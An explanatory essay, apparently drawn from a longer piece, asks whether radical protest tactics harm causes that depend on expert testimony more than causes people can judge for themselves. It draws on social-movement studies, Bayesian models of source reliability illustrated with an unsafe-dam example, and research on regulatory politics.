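# Do Radical Tactics Do More Harm to Causes That Depend on Experts?

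## What does it mean to say that technical causes suffer more from radical tactics?

The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radical members cause in the support, funding or influence of its moderates. Moderates use methods that most outsiders accept, such as lobbying, research, lawsuits and lawful rallies. The radical flank consists of the people whose tactics or demands outsiders find much less acceptable. Scholars of social movements have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the effect usually helps or hurts moderates, and what determines which it does.

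According to one proposal, a radical flank does more harm to a cause that rests on facts most people have to take from experts than to one that rests on facts anyone can see. Nobody can test this claim until its terms are defined.

### The effect in both directions

Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) to describe the revolutionary women's groups next to which other feminist organisations "could appear respectable". The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect and in 1984 published the first systematic study of it, on the funding of Black organisations in the United States. He found that moderate organisations received more money as radical ones emerged.

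Haines developed the argument in a 1988 book. According to Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines ranked seven civil rights organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and traced what each received from outside donors such as churches, unions, foundations and the government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while the income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' funding, contrary to the popular view that militants had only provoked a white backlash.

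The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Morgan pointed out that 46 percent of the income data was estimated or missing, and that Haines had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he gave both groups some of the credit. Another possible explanation is that donors gave more to the Urban League because the whole movement was growing and in the news.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015) collected three explanations from earlier scholars of how radicals can help moderates: moderates look less threatening to elites by comparison, they attract support from the public or third parties, and radicals can create a crisis that the authorities resolve in the moderates' favour. The ways radicals can do harm are more familiar. Opponents point to the radicals and say the whole movement is like them, and a government that wants to repress the moderates gains an excuse. When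 Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, they found no general effect, good or bad, of a simultaneous armed challenge.

Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how much legitimacy outsiders grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. The same sit-in could be ordinary for a student and shocking for a professor of atmospheric physics. The definition covers both demands and tactics, but the claim about technical causes concerns tactics. The two often differ in how radical they are, since a group can make an extreme demand politely or block a road for a modest one.

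### Complexity and reliance on experts

The word "technical" also conflates two properties. Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge a layperson needs to check a cause's main factual claim. Reliance on expert authority is the extent to which people accept that claim because experts say so.

The complexity of an issue is different from how much a cause's supporters rely on experts to understand it. Most parents campaigning about locked fire exits at a school might take the fire inspector's word that the doors are locked, though any of them could walk over and push the doors. They would be relying on an expert about something simple. Whether fish feel pain is a hard question in neuroscience, but a man who opposes angling because he thinks they do may have decided this by watching a fish thrash on a hook, hardly relying on experts at all.

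A cause is exposed when people believe its claims on an expert's word and have nothing else to rely on once they stop trusting the expert. The man would still believe what he saw even if neuroscientists were discredited. If the fire inspector turned out to be dishonest, the parents would be in doubt only until somebody tried the doors.

People hold many beliefs on the word of experts, and for good reason. The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. In his analysis, a layperson B can have good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. B's reasons show that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for p itself. In the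 harder cases, B could not do the inquiry or judge its merits, and may not even understand how the evidence supports the conclusion.

Hardwig thought that if B tried to read up on every subject instead of relying on experts, B's beliefs would become cruder and less reliable. Checking one expert by asking another only lengthens the chain of reliance. Experts also have to rely on others outside their own fields. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, all experimentalists, none of whom could have made the revisions to theory that their results might require.

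Other philosophers have disputed parts of this view. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects the claim that a person who believes on testimony has no evidence for the belief. The disagreement matters little here, because on either account B's reasons come through A.

An exception that Hardwig allowed matters more. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions do more damage among laypeople than among fellow experts, because a biased physicist's colleagues can test her argument, while laypeople have to rely on her word.

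Hardwig's argument is the basis for the claim about radical tactics. When a climate scientist glues her hand to a road, onlookers learn something about how much she wants a particular outcome, though the temperature record is unchanged. Some may take the act as a sign of bias, and others as a sign of sincerity. But Hardwig described how a rational layperson ought to reason, and did not measure how real audiences respond.

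### Which side the experts are on

Movements with a technical case differ in what they want from experts. Climate campaigners appeal to an expert consensus, while people who campaign against vaccines or dispute the safety of approved genetically modified crops oppose one. Other movements side with one camp of divided experts, as opponents of nuclear power did in the 1970s and people who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI do now.

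A fall in public trust in experts would directly hurt a climate group, because it relies mainly on what scientists say to persuade a doubtful public. The same fall might help a campaign against vaccines, but that campaign could still suffer if its radicals made its own doctors and spokespeople look like cranks.

The effect of radical tactics is harder to predict when experts disagree. Hardwig granted that a layperson must then suspend belief or decide on some nonrational basis, unless there is a way to tell which experts are better. Small signs of who is competent and disinterested could therefore matter a lot, and laypeople could rank a camp's experts lower if it has unruly allies. But people who have given up on the technical question may decide on other grounds, such as whether they trust the company that runs the reactor. In that case, radical tactics would work about as they do in any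 other cause.

The claim therefore applies most directly to a movement that needs the public to believe experts, whether all of them or one group of them. It may not apply to a cause that is merely complicated.

### The claim as a comparison

"More" is the important word in the claim. For any cause, let E be the support that moderates have with a radical flank present, minus the support they would have had without it. The claim is then:

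E (cause that depends on experts) − E (cause that people can judge for themselves) < 0

The invented figures below give E in percentage points of the public.

| Invented case | E, expert-dependent cause | E, cause people can judge | Difference | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −6 | 0 | No |
| B | −6 | −10 | +4 | No |
| C | −6 | +2 | −8 | Yes |
| D | +1 | +5 | −4 | Yes |

A researcher who studied only the expert-dependent cause would find the same six-point loss in cases A, B and C and could not tell them apart. In A, radical tactics put people off regardless of the cause. In B, the technical cause lost less support than an ordinary cause did. Only in C does the loss have anything to do with experts. In D, radical tactics helped the technical cause, but the claim still holds because they would have helped an ordinary cause more. A study showing that a disruptive climate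 group raised or lowered support for moderate climate groups therefore cannot settle the question by itself.

Haines's civil rights study shows the effects of radical tactics on a cause that didn't depend on experts, since people could see for themselves that a bus was segregated. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) examines another such cause, the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. It found that conflict between women's groups could help the campaign for an equal rights amendment by contributing to a radical flank effect. Comparing these successes with a failure by climate or anti-nuclear radicals would not show how much dependence on experts matters, because the causes differ in too many other ways.

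The political scientist Devashree Gupta proposed in 2002 a list of conditions that gives an idea of how many. Rooney (2024), in *Harmony in Discord*, a bachelor's thesis that applied Gupta's scheme to the civil rights movement, set them out:

- The movement has split into groups with different aims or tactics.
- Outsiders recognise the split.
- The moderates are able and willing to set themselves apart from the radicals.
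- The government, firms or elites under pressure are vulnerable.
- Concessions to the moderates are cheap enough to make.

None of the five involves expertise, but several could happen to vary with it. Rebuilding a country's energy supply costs far more than desegregating a lunch counter. If radicals helped civil rights moderates and hurt climate moderates, the cost of the concession might explain the difference, rather than the cause's dependence on experts. A cleaner test would keep the cause and the tactic the same and vary only how much the audience has to rely on experts.

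Researchers have tested other conditions in roughly this way. Grandy and Hiatt analysed opposition to hydroelectric plants in the United States from 1987 to 2019 and compared cases by how much discretion the regulators had. The radical flank effect was stronger and the business did worse when discretion was high, but the effect reversed and the business did better when discretion was low. Hydropower is technical in all of these cases, so technical complexity alone cannot explain why the effect changed direction. This doesn't refute the claim, which is about an average difference between kinds of cause, but it suggests that other conditions can outweigh that difference.

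### Who believes it, and who doesn't

A commenter made a version of this claim in an online debate about PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The commenter, who claimed no expertise in the history, had the impression that protest works best against simple and widespread political oppression, while complex technical issues usually advance by "higher-bandwidth methods", meaning the work of analysts in think tanks, governments and companies, and writing that moves elite opinion. The commenter's example of success was the work on nuclear strategy by staff at RAND, an American research institute. The commenter also thought environmentalism had hurt its own aims by opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

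This claim is wider than the one in the table. It covers all protest, including lawful marches, and much of the worry is that a movement that recruits by emotion will fill up with people who misunderstand the problem. That is a different problem from a few radicals making people stop listening to the movement's experts, and either could happen without the other.

PauseAI's defender in the exchange answered with the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. Those examples don't help much, because people could judge those causes for themselves, and the commenter had already said that protest works for such causes. Two other replies are better. The defender denied that the public needs the technical detail, since anyone can grasp that "creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous". If that's right, the case for a pause may be complex without depending much on experts,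 like the case against angling. The defender also doubted that quiet expertise gets results, since careful people had warned about pandemics long before Covid and institutions did little. On this argument, a radical flank could be worthwhile in a technical cause even if it helps less there, as in case D.

A climate example supports the opposite view more directly. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* describes what happened after McKibben, a writer and activist, demanded that investors sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies. Part of his idea entered the language of finance as "stranded assets" and "unburnable carbon". Business journals took it up, and investors, insurance companies and the Governor of the Bank of England began to spread the message. A radical position seems to have brought the cause new experts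 rather than driving them away. But McKibben was radical in what he asked for, so his success is weaker evidence about what happens when activists block roads or damage property.

### Support, trust and policy

The table shows support for the moderates, which is also what much of the research measures. Haines's main measure was money. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* describes a systematic overview by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) of how radical groups influence public support for moderate activists. Testing the claim about technical causes requires measuring at least two more outcomes, trust in experts and policy.

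Technical causes are supposed to suffer more because they depend on trust in experts, so a study that doesn't measure that trust can show a loss of support but not whether trust in experts had anything to do with it. Trust can also change independently of support. After a disruptive protest, a moderate climate charity might gain members while people who already doubted climate scientists come to doubt them more, and the charity's accounts would show only the gain.

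A movement can also win policy changes while losing public support. A government that dislikes the radicals may still make concessions to the moderates to end the trouble. Haines read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 partly in this way, as responses to long-standing demands from moderates that officials preferred to the radicals' demands.

Moderates can also win without producing a policy that the radicals consider good. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, an essay on AI safety, describes people digging for treasure in a collapsing cave. Some of them want everyone to leave. After a rock falls, the moderates persuade the reckless diggers to put on helmets. The moderates have gained support, but everyone is still in the cave.

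## How could radical tactics weaken trust in experts?

Suppose that three engineers announce that the dam above a town is unsafe. Residents can't inspect the foundations, so they have little to go on except the engineers' word. A campaign to drain the reservoir forms around the announcement. Most of its members write letters and go to hearings, but a few chain themselves to the sluice gates and shut the power station for a day. For the protest to make a resident less likely to believe in the danger, several things have to happen in turn:

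1. She hears about the protest and finds it unacceptable.
2. She thinks worse of the protesters, perhaps as fanatics.
3. She connects the protesters with the engineers.
4. She therefore trusts the engineers less.
5. She becomes less sure that the dam is unsafe, because their word was her main reason for thinking so.

The protest may not weaken her trust in the engineers, because the process can fail at any step. She may never hear of the protest, or she may admire it. She may think the protesters are foolish but still trust the engineers. She may also have seen the cracks herself, so she doesn't have to take the engineers' word for them.

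Even if the chain holds for some people, it may be hard to detect in a survey of everyone. Suppose half the residents think worse of the protesters, half of those connect the protesters with the engineers, and half of those rely on the engineers for their belief about the dam. Then only one resident in eight becomes less sure about the dam. If those residents' confidence fell by 20 points, the town's average would fall by 2.5 points.

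### Judging the speaker

Psychologists have studied how a speaker's standing affects persuasion since at least the early 1950s. According to source credibility theory, which grew out of this work, a message's persuasiveness depends partly on how competent and trustworthy people think the speaker is. A speaker can have one quality without the other. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) give the example of a carpenter who knows all about wood but has surplus wood to sell, so he may recommend it for a job it doesn't suit.

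Residents learn little from a protest about whether an engineer understands concrete. So if radical tactics damage credibility, they probably do so by making people doubt the speaker's motives.

Some evidence suggests that doubts about a scientist's motives matter more than doubts about their training. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 American college students scientific claims, mostly medical, each attributed to a named scientist. The claims were obscure or invented so that students wouldn't already have firm opinions about them. Some came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher, and students rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. Learning that the scientist had a financial interest in the result lowered acceptance by 0.59 points, about as much as learning that the study had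 a flaw, such as a missing control group (0.63). Learning that the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study lowered it by 0.79. Learning that the scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards lowered it by only 0.07, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Wanting a reservoir drained is different from taking a company's money, however, and an engineer who joins a blockade probably stands to lose income. The experiment by Barnes and colleagues also tested only attacks on the person who had made the claim, so it doesn't show whether distrust spreads from one person to another.

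People say they rely on rather different cues when judging scientists. Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, asked Americans to rate 22 cues for deciding which of two disagreeing groups of scientists was right. They rated experience, quality of research and credentials highest. Yet the students in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues ignored poor credentials. This may be because Johnson asked about groups and Barnes and colleagues asked about individuals, but people may also be poor judges of what sways them. In Johnson's focus groups before the survey, participants stressed whether scientists had a financial stake, whether they had been right before, whether their research was cautious or reckless, and how many studies supported each side. Joining a protest is not one of these cues, though a resident might well take a reckless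 protest as a sign of reckless research.

The weakest step in this explanation seems to be the association between the protesters and the engineers. That association is strongest when an engineer is among the protesters chained to the sluice gates. It is weaker when the engineers only speak at the campaign's rallies, and weaker still when they share nothing with the protesters except a conclusion. The dam's owners have an obvious reason to strengthen it by calling the engineers activists. Trust in the engineers could also extend to the protesters, since a resident who has known one of the engineers for years might decide that the protesters must have a point.

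### Putting numbers on trust

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann worked out how much a report from an instrument that may be unreliable should raise someone's belief in a hypothesis. Their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* applied the same approach to witnesses. For simplicity, they assumed that a source either always reports the truth or is a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The listener doesn't know which kind a source is.

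Three probabilities then determine what she should believe:

- h is the probability she gave the claim before hearing the report.
- r is the probability that the source is reliable, judged from everything except this report.
- a is the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway.

Bovens and Hartmann's full model has an extra stage between the hypothesis and the report, for cases where the instrument measures only a consequence of the hypothesis. Without that stage, her belief after the report is:

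h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

The top line is the probability that the claim is true and the source asserts it, either because the source is reliable or because it is unreliable and happens to assert the claim. The bottom line adds the probability that the claim is false but the source asserts it, which only an unreliable source would do.

In an illustrative case with one engineer, a resident initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the dam is unsafe (h = 0.2). She thinks the engineer has an 80 percent chance of being reliable (r = 0.8), and that an unreliable engineer would have a 50 percent chance of calling the dam unsafe (a = 0.5). If the engineer calls it unsafe, the top line is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the extra term in the bottom line is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. Her belief that the dam is unsafe rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

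If the protest lowers r to 0.6, the same report raises her belief only to 0.50. The protest can also change her view of a. Once she thinks of the engineer as a campaigner, she may reason that he would call the dam unsafe whatever his tests showed. If r is 0.6 and a is 0.9, her belief rises only to 0.40. If r stays at 0.8 and only a rises, from 0.5 to 0.9, her belief is 0.58. So the protest can weaken the effect of the engineer's report even if she thinks he is as likely to be reliable as before, provided she now thinks that an unreliable engineer would almost certainly have said the same thing.

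In another town, no engineer has spoken, but residents can see water coming through the dam wall. If such a leak is nine times as likely when the dam is unsafe, a resident who starts with a 0.2 probability that it is unsafe should move to 0.69 when she sees the leak. The engineer's report had the same effect before the protest, because it was also nine times as likely if the dam was unsafe. But the resident who sees the leak would stay at 0.69 even if she stopped trusting every engineer in the country, so the protest that lowered belief by 19 points in the engineer's town would not lower hers.

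The claim about technical causes requires a difference like this, though this one is in belief rather than support. A campaign that opposes the experts is in a different position, because it may only need to keep people in doubt.

Many causes have both direct evidence, like the leak, and expert testimony, like the engineer's warning. A resident with both would be 95 percent confident that the dam is unsafe, and the fall in r from 0.8 to 0.6 would lower that only to 90 percent. Anyone with other reasons to think the dam unsafe would also lose little confidence. Someone who initially thought the chance was 1 percent would fall from about 8 percent to 4 percent, because the engineer had hardly persuaded him. Most of the damage falls on people who were doubtful until the experts persuaded them, and a movement trying to win over a sceptical public needs these people most.

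Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used a similar model and tested one of its predictions, that trust multiplies the force of evidence instead of adding a fixed amount to it. In their study, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues, including one about whether a new drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, which may differ from how convinced they would have been themselves. Both the source and the amount of evidence mattered, and together, fifty experiments and *Science* raised the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. If trust does multiply evidence, distrust would weaken a movement's case more when its evidence is strong than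 when it is weak.

The engineer can't easily repair the damage with better evidence, either. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a partly reliable source can change people's beliefs only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. At r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the engineer's announcement is at most four times as likely if the dam is unsafe as if it is safe. A more precise survey of the foundations won't raise that limit, because residents have only his word for what the survey found.

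The engineer also loses some credibility just by saying something surprising. If the resident thought a claim had a one-in-five chance of being true, and an engineer with r = 0.8 asserts it, the same arithmetic shows that she should lower her estimate of his reliability to 0.62. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people judge a source partly by how expected its claim is. A movement with alarming news therefore starts at a disadvantage, even before it uses radical tactics.

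### Three experts or one campaign?

Agreement among experts can overcome this disadvantage, provided they reached their views separately. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if what one reports is unaffected by what the others report. When three independent engineers each have r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, their agreement raises a resident's confidence in their claim from 0.2 to over 0.99.

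But she may not see the three as independent. She may think they all use the same method of calculation, so that either all of them are reliable or none is. If they are unreliable, each still gives his own random answer, so three matching answers are some evidence that they aren't guessing, and her belief is 0.89. Or she may decide that the campaign wrote one statement and three people signed it. She then counts it as a single report, and her belief returns to 0.69.

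The table gives these values again with the figures for r = 0.6, keeping h = 0.2 and a = 0.5 throughout.

| How the resident sees the engineers | Belief at r = 0.8 | Belief at r = 0.6 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent experts | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Three experts who share one reliability | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| One voice | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Three experts who remain independent can lose a lot of credibility without much effect on what the public believes. But radical tactics could make them look less reliable and less independent at the same time, which would lower the resident's confidence from 0.99 to 0.50. Ordinary campaigning could cause some of this damage too. A joint letter from three engineers shows that they agree, but it may also make them look like a pressure group.

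The experiment by Madsen and colleagues suggests that people do discount experts who share a background. A hundred online participants read that three economists, one after another, had predicted a stock market crash within six months. Their estimate of the chance of a crash rose from 29 percent to 65 percent. They trusted the first economist less after his prediction and more again as the others agreed with him, which is what Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Then they learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. Belief in the crash fell to 32 percent if the school had a bad reputation, and to 55 percent even if it had an excellent one.

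The excellent school is the more informative case because participants had no reason to doubt the economists' training. The effect was much smaller for a claim that people already found likely, that Norway's salmon population would grow. Belief in that claim fell from 81 to 78 percent when the biologists had attended the same excellent school. Madsen and colleagues called the study exploratory, and attending the same school is very different from joining the same blockade. Still, the results fit the idea that belief in a surprising claim depends more on experts having reached it separately.

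Bovens and Hartmann proved that two matching reports from one source sometimes count for more than one report from each of two independent sources. This happens when 2(1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than 1, where r is the probability that a source is reliable and a is the probability that it would make the claim if it were unreliable. Both must be low. When such a source makes the claim twice, the repetition is good evidence that it isn't guessing. But people expect a campaigner against a dam to call it unsafe even if the campaigner is unreliable. For experts whom the public has come to see as campaigners, a is therefore high, and repeating a claim doesn't give them this advantage.

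People use the perceived scientific consensus to judge climate scientists as well as climate change. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2016), in *Public reception of climate science*, list perceived consensus and the perceived reliability of scientists among the factors that can limit trust in people who communicate the science. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) examined the connection between the two in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. In the control group, perceptions of scientists' credibility accounted for up to about 40 percent of the effect that hearing about the consensus had on belief in climate change.

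Most of that 40 percent came from seeing climate scientists as skilled, which is a reason for some caution about this mechanism. If people take a consensus seriously because it shows that scientists know their subject, the consensus may keep much of its effect even when a protest raises doubts, as long as those doubts are only about scientists' motives.

### How the same protest could raise trust

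Residents could also draw favourable conclusions from the blockade, such as that the people in it are sincere. Suppose an engineer chains himself to a gate, gets arrested and loses his job. A resident who suspected him of exaggerating to win consulting work now has a reason to drop the suspicion. If she raises r from 0.8 to 0.9, her belief in the danger rises from 0.69 to 0.83.

She may even have held his earlier calm against him, reasoning that someone who really thought a dam was about to drown a town would do more than publish a technical report. To a listener who reasons this way, a protest makes the expert's behavior consistent with what he says.

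But sacrifice is evidence of honesty, and honest people can be wrong. The engineer's arrest gives residents who thought he was lying a reason to reconsider, while those who thought he was obsessed will feel that it proves them right. Many people may decide both that he is sincere and that he would never admit the dam was safe. If r and a both rise to 0.9, belief is 0.73, slightly higher than before the protest. If r rises only to 0.87, belief is 0.68, slightly lower than before. Since such a small difference in r can turn a gain into a loss, it would be surprising if sacrifice had the same effect on every audience. The experiments on protesting scientists are directly relevant to this question.

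Engineers who stay away from the sluice gates may benefit from the contrast with the radicals, whose exaggerations give them something to correct. If the protesters claim that the dam will burst by Christmas and an engineer publicly replies that the risk is serious but spread over 20 years, she shows that she doesn't endorse every alarming claim. A resident could then reasonably lower a from 0.5 to 0.2, which would raise the resident's belief to 0.84.

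This only works if residents can tell the engineer and the protesters apart, which is also one of Gupta's general conditions for a radical flank effect. Otherwise, the protesters' exaggeration may make residents trust the engineer less. Correcting allies also has drawbacks, since the campaign may need their volunteers and the dam's owners will quote the correction.

Radical tactics can still help by drawing attention, even if they do nothing for credibility. Suppose that only 30 percent of residents have heard the engineers' report, and that they believe the claim at 0.69 while everyone else remains at 0.2. The average across the town is 0.35. A blockade then gets the report onto the evening news, so that 60 percent hear it, but it also lowers r to 0.6. Belief among those who have heard the report falls to 0.50, but the town's average rises to 0.38. On these assumptions, the experts' audience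 has to grow by about 64 percent for average belief to rise.

Attention should therefore help a new cause more than one that everybody already knows. If 80 percent of residents had heard the report before the blockade, no increase in its audience could make up for the lost trust. News coverage also has to present the experts' case as well as show pictures of chained protesters. If viewers learn only that the road to the dam was closed, the engineers lose trust and gain no new listeners.

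### What the model leaves out

The formula is a rule for a fair-minded listener who knows nothing about how the source formed its opinion. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticised Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers and for considering only full independence and full dependence. Both criticisms matter here because a biased engineer doesn't answer at random, and real experts usually share some of their training and data. Raising *a* is a crude way to represent bias, and it leaves out the possibility that a biased expert still pays some attention to the facts.

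The model also leaves out the possibility that people come to believe the opposite of what a source reports. At r = 0, when the resident is certain that the engineer is a randomiser, she ignores him and stays at 0.2. If she took him for a liar, she should go below 0.2. Some political opponents of a movement may well treat its experts as liars, and a protest that moved people from indifference to hostility would do more damage than any of the figures above indicate.

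The model also assumes that r is independent of whether the claim is true, but people often decide whom to trust based on who agrees with them. Partisans who reason this way already have little trust in the experts if they dislike the experts' conclusion, so a protest can't lower it much, and they will make excuses for the protest if they like the conclusion. Radical tactics would then change few minds in either camp.

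Polarisation doesn't require that sort of bias, though. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter used a Bayesian model to show that the same evidence can drive people's beliefs apart simply because they started with different opinions about how reliable its sources were. An average change in trust might therefore hide two groups moving in opposite directions. *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, a 2025 article in *Science Communication*, questions in its abstract whether being credible still means being persuasive now that science has become polarised.

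Zenker (2012), in *The Explanatory Value of Cognitive Asymmetries in Policy Controversies*, objects to the view that laypeople who can't follow an argument rely on trust instead. He argues that audiences respond to the content of what experts say, with trust making it more persuasive, and that policy disputes often depend on values. The Welsh students' responses support his first point, since they gave fifty experiments more weight than one even when the news came by junk email. His second point could apply to a resident who fully accepts that the dam is unsafe but still wants to keep the reservoir because her business depends on it. A protest could win or lose her support for the campaign without changing what she believes about the dam.

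Some experts have no visible connection with the activists. Suppose the blockade has led the resident to treat the three engineers as a single source with r = 0.6, which leaves her confidence in their conclusion at 0.50. A government inspector nobody associates with the campaign then examines the dam and reaches the same conclusion. If she gives him r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, his report alone raises her confidence to 0.90.

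## Does it matter that technical questions are often settled by specialists?

In many places a safety agency would decide what happens to the reservoir, not the residents below the dam. The agency would listen to the dam's owners, its own inspectors and perhaps the three engineers. If its staff stop returning the engineers' calls after the blockade, the campaign has lost access it needs to the decision-makers, even if every resident trusts the engineers as much as before.

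Radical tactics could therefore hurt a technical cause without changing what the public believes. The amount of harm would depend on who decides and how moderates get to speak to them.

### Complexity and attention

The political scientist William Gormley argued in 1986 that the politics of regulation varies with an issue's technical complexity and its salience, or how much it matters to the public. The table shows his names for the four patterns, with an example of each.

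| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics: smoking in restaurants | Operating room politics: the safety of a new drug |
| **Low salience** | Street-level politics: licences for barbers | Board room politics: how much capital a bank must hold |

Politicians, journalists and citizen groups are drawn to issues that many people care about. Complexity keeps many of them out, because they can't say much that a regulator would find useful about, for example, a bank's capital. When few people care about a complex issue, regulators, firms and their professional advisers largely settle it among themselves. When many people care, politicians want to act but still need specialists to tell them what would work.

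Gormley had already tested part of this idea. For *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983), he analysed data from 51 American public utility commissions and drew on interviews with 284 advocates, executives and regulators in 12 states. He found that citizen groups were effective on issues with low technical complexity. State officials who spoke for consumers, such as attorneys general, were effective when consumers' interests didn't conflict much with one another.

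If citizen groups have little influence on complex issues, most of them have little to lose there. A group that has hired specialists and spent years building a reputation for accurate figures has more to lose. Gormley also found that issues within the same field differ in complexity. An agency might ignore the dam campaign's volunteers about whether the foundations are strong enough, but listen to them about whether the owners should install a warning siren.

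### Whose expertise wins when nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why people with expertise have an advantage when an issue gets little attention. He studied the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. These rules can determine who keeps their job, but voters rarely notice them. In *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, a chapter on a contrasting case, he argues that political parties have little reason to develop expertise on a question that neither voters nor the media care about.

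This leaves managers unopposed. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, he thinks managers rely mainly on strong lobbying and on legislators and reporters deferring to their expertise. His main finding, in the book's final chapter, is that business loses influence over an issue as the public cares more about it.

The experts who win in Culpepper's cases work for the companies that the rules are supposed to govern. This weakens the argument that a technical cause should keep quiet to protect its standing with officials. The dam's owners have engineers too, probably more of them, and the agency may have known them for years. A campaign with three good engineers could go on losing indefinitely even with access to the agency.

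### Two predictions

One prediction is that radicals endanger their moderates' access to officials. An agency official who invites an outside engineer onto an advisory panel takes a small risk, because superiors will question the choice if the engineer embarrasses the agency. After a blockade by radicals, the official may still believe the engineer's figures but decide that someone else would cause less trouble. The engineer would then lose influence without losing credibility. This should do the most damage where moderates need a reputation to take part, as they did in the licensing hearings for American nuclear plants.

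The other prediction is that radicals attract enough attention to move the decision to a legislature, a court or a ballot. Access to the agency then matters less, and the owners' advantage shrinks.

An example with invented figures shows when a blockade is worth the risk. Suppose that moderates with good access would win 30 percent of the time at the agency. A blockade lowers this to 20 percent if the decision stays there, but raises it to 40 percent if the decision moves to the legislature. The blockade helps only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of moving the decision. If the moderates would have won only 22 percent of the time without it, and the other figures stay the same, that chance needs to be only more than 10 percent.

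So this mechanism could make radical tactics either more or less harmful to technical causes than to others. Moderates in a technical cause have more to lose at the agency, because speaking about a technical issue takes years of preparation that a simple issue doesn't require. But technical issues are also more likely to be stuck in places where the other side's experts dominate, so moving the issue elsewhere could gain them more. A complex cause that is already famous may be in the worst position, because more attention won't help it much and the politicians who have taken up the issue still consult specialists.

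Activists can sometimes make an issue salient. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles that build on Culpepper's idea, treats salience as something people construct rather than a fixed property of a policy area. Bonardi and Keim, in *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues*, describe how activists set off cascades in which people take up a concern because they assume that others who hold it know something (an information cascade) or because they don't want to look bad (a reputation cascade). In the United States, consumer groups and expert reports had made fatty and sugary food a widely salient issue by 2003, after several years of publicity against companies such as McDonald's and Kraft. That campaign relied on publicity and expert reports, so a cause can leave quiet politics without a radical flank.

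But a brief spell of public attention may not be enough to change how much discretion Congress gives agencies. Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* examined American laws from 1947 to 1992 that gave policymaking authority to the executive branch. Congress left agencies less discretion in areas that the public tended to name as the country's most important problem over the long term. Once Lavertu accounted for this long-term attention, the level of attention when a law passed predicted little or nothing about how much discretion it gave.

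This counts against the more hopeful prediction. A blockade may get a week of news coverage, while in Lavertu's data, the attention associated with less delegation lasted for years. But he compared broad policy areas, and a single protest could still bring a decision about one dam before a legislature.

### Scientists and the ozone layer

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas edited an issue of the journal *International Organization* on epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Haas argued that when governments are uncertain, they turn to such networks. Members then advise ministers, take posts in agencies and negotiate with officials abroad who know the same literature. Their influence depends much more on officials' opinion of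 them than on the public's.

One of his cases was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Hardly anyone outside their field could check this reasoning.

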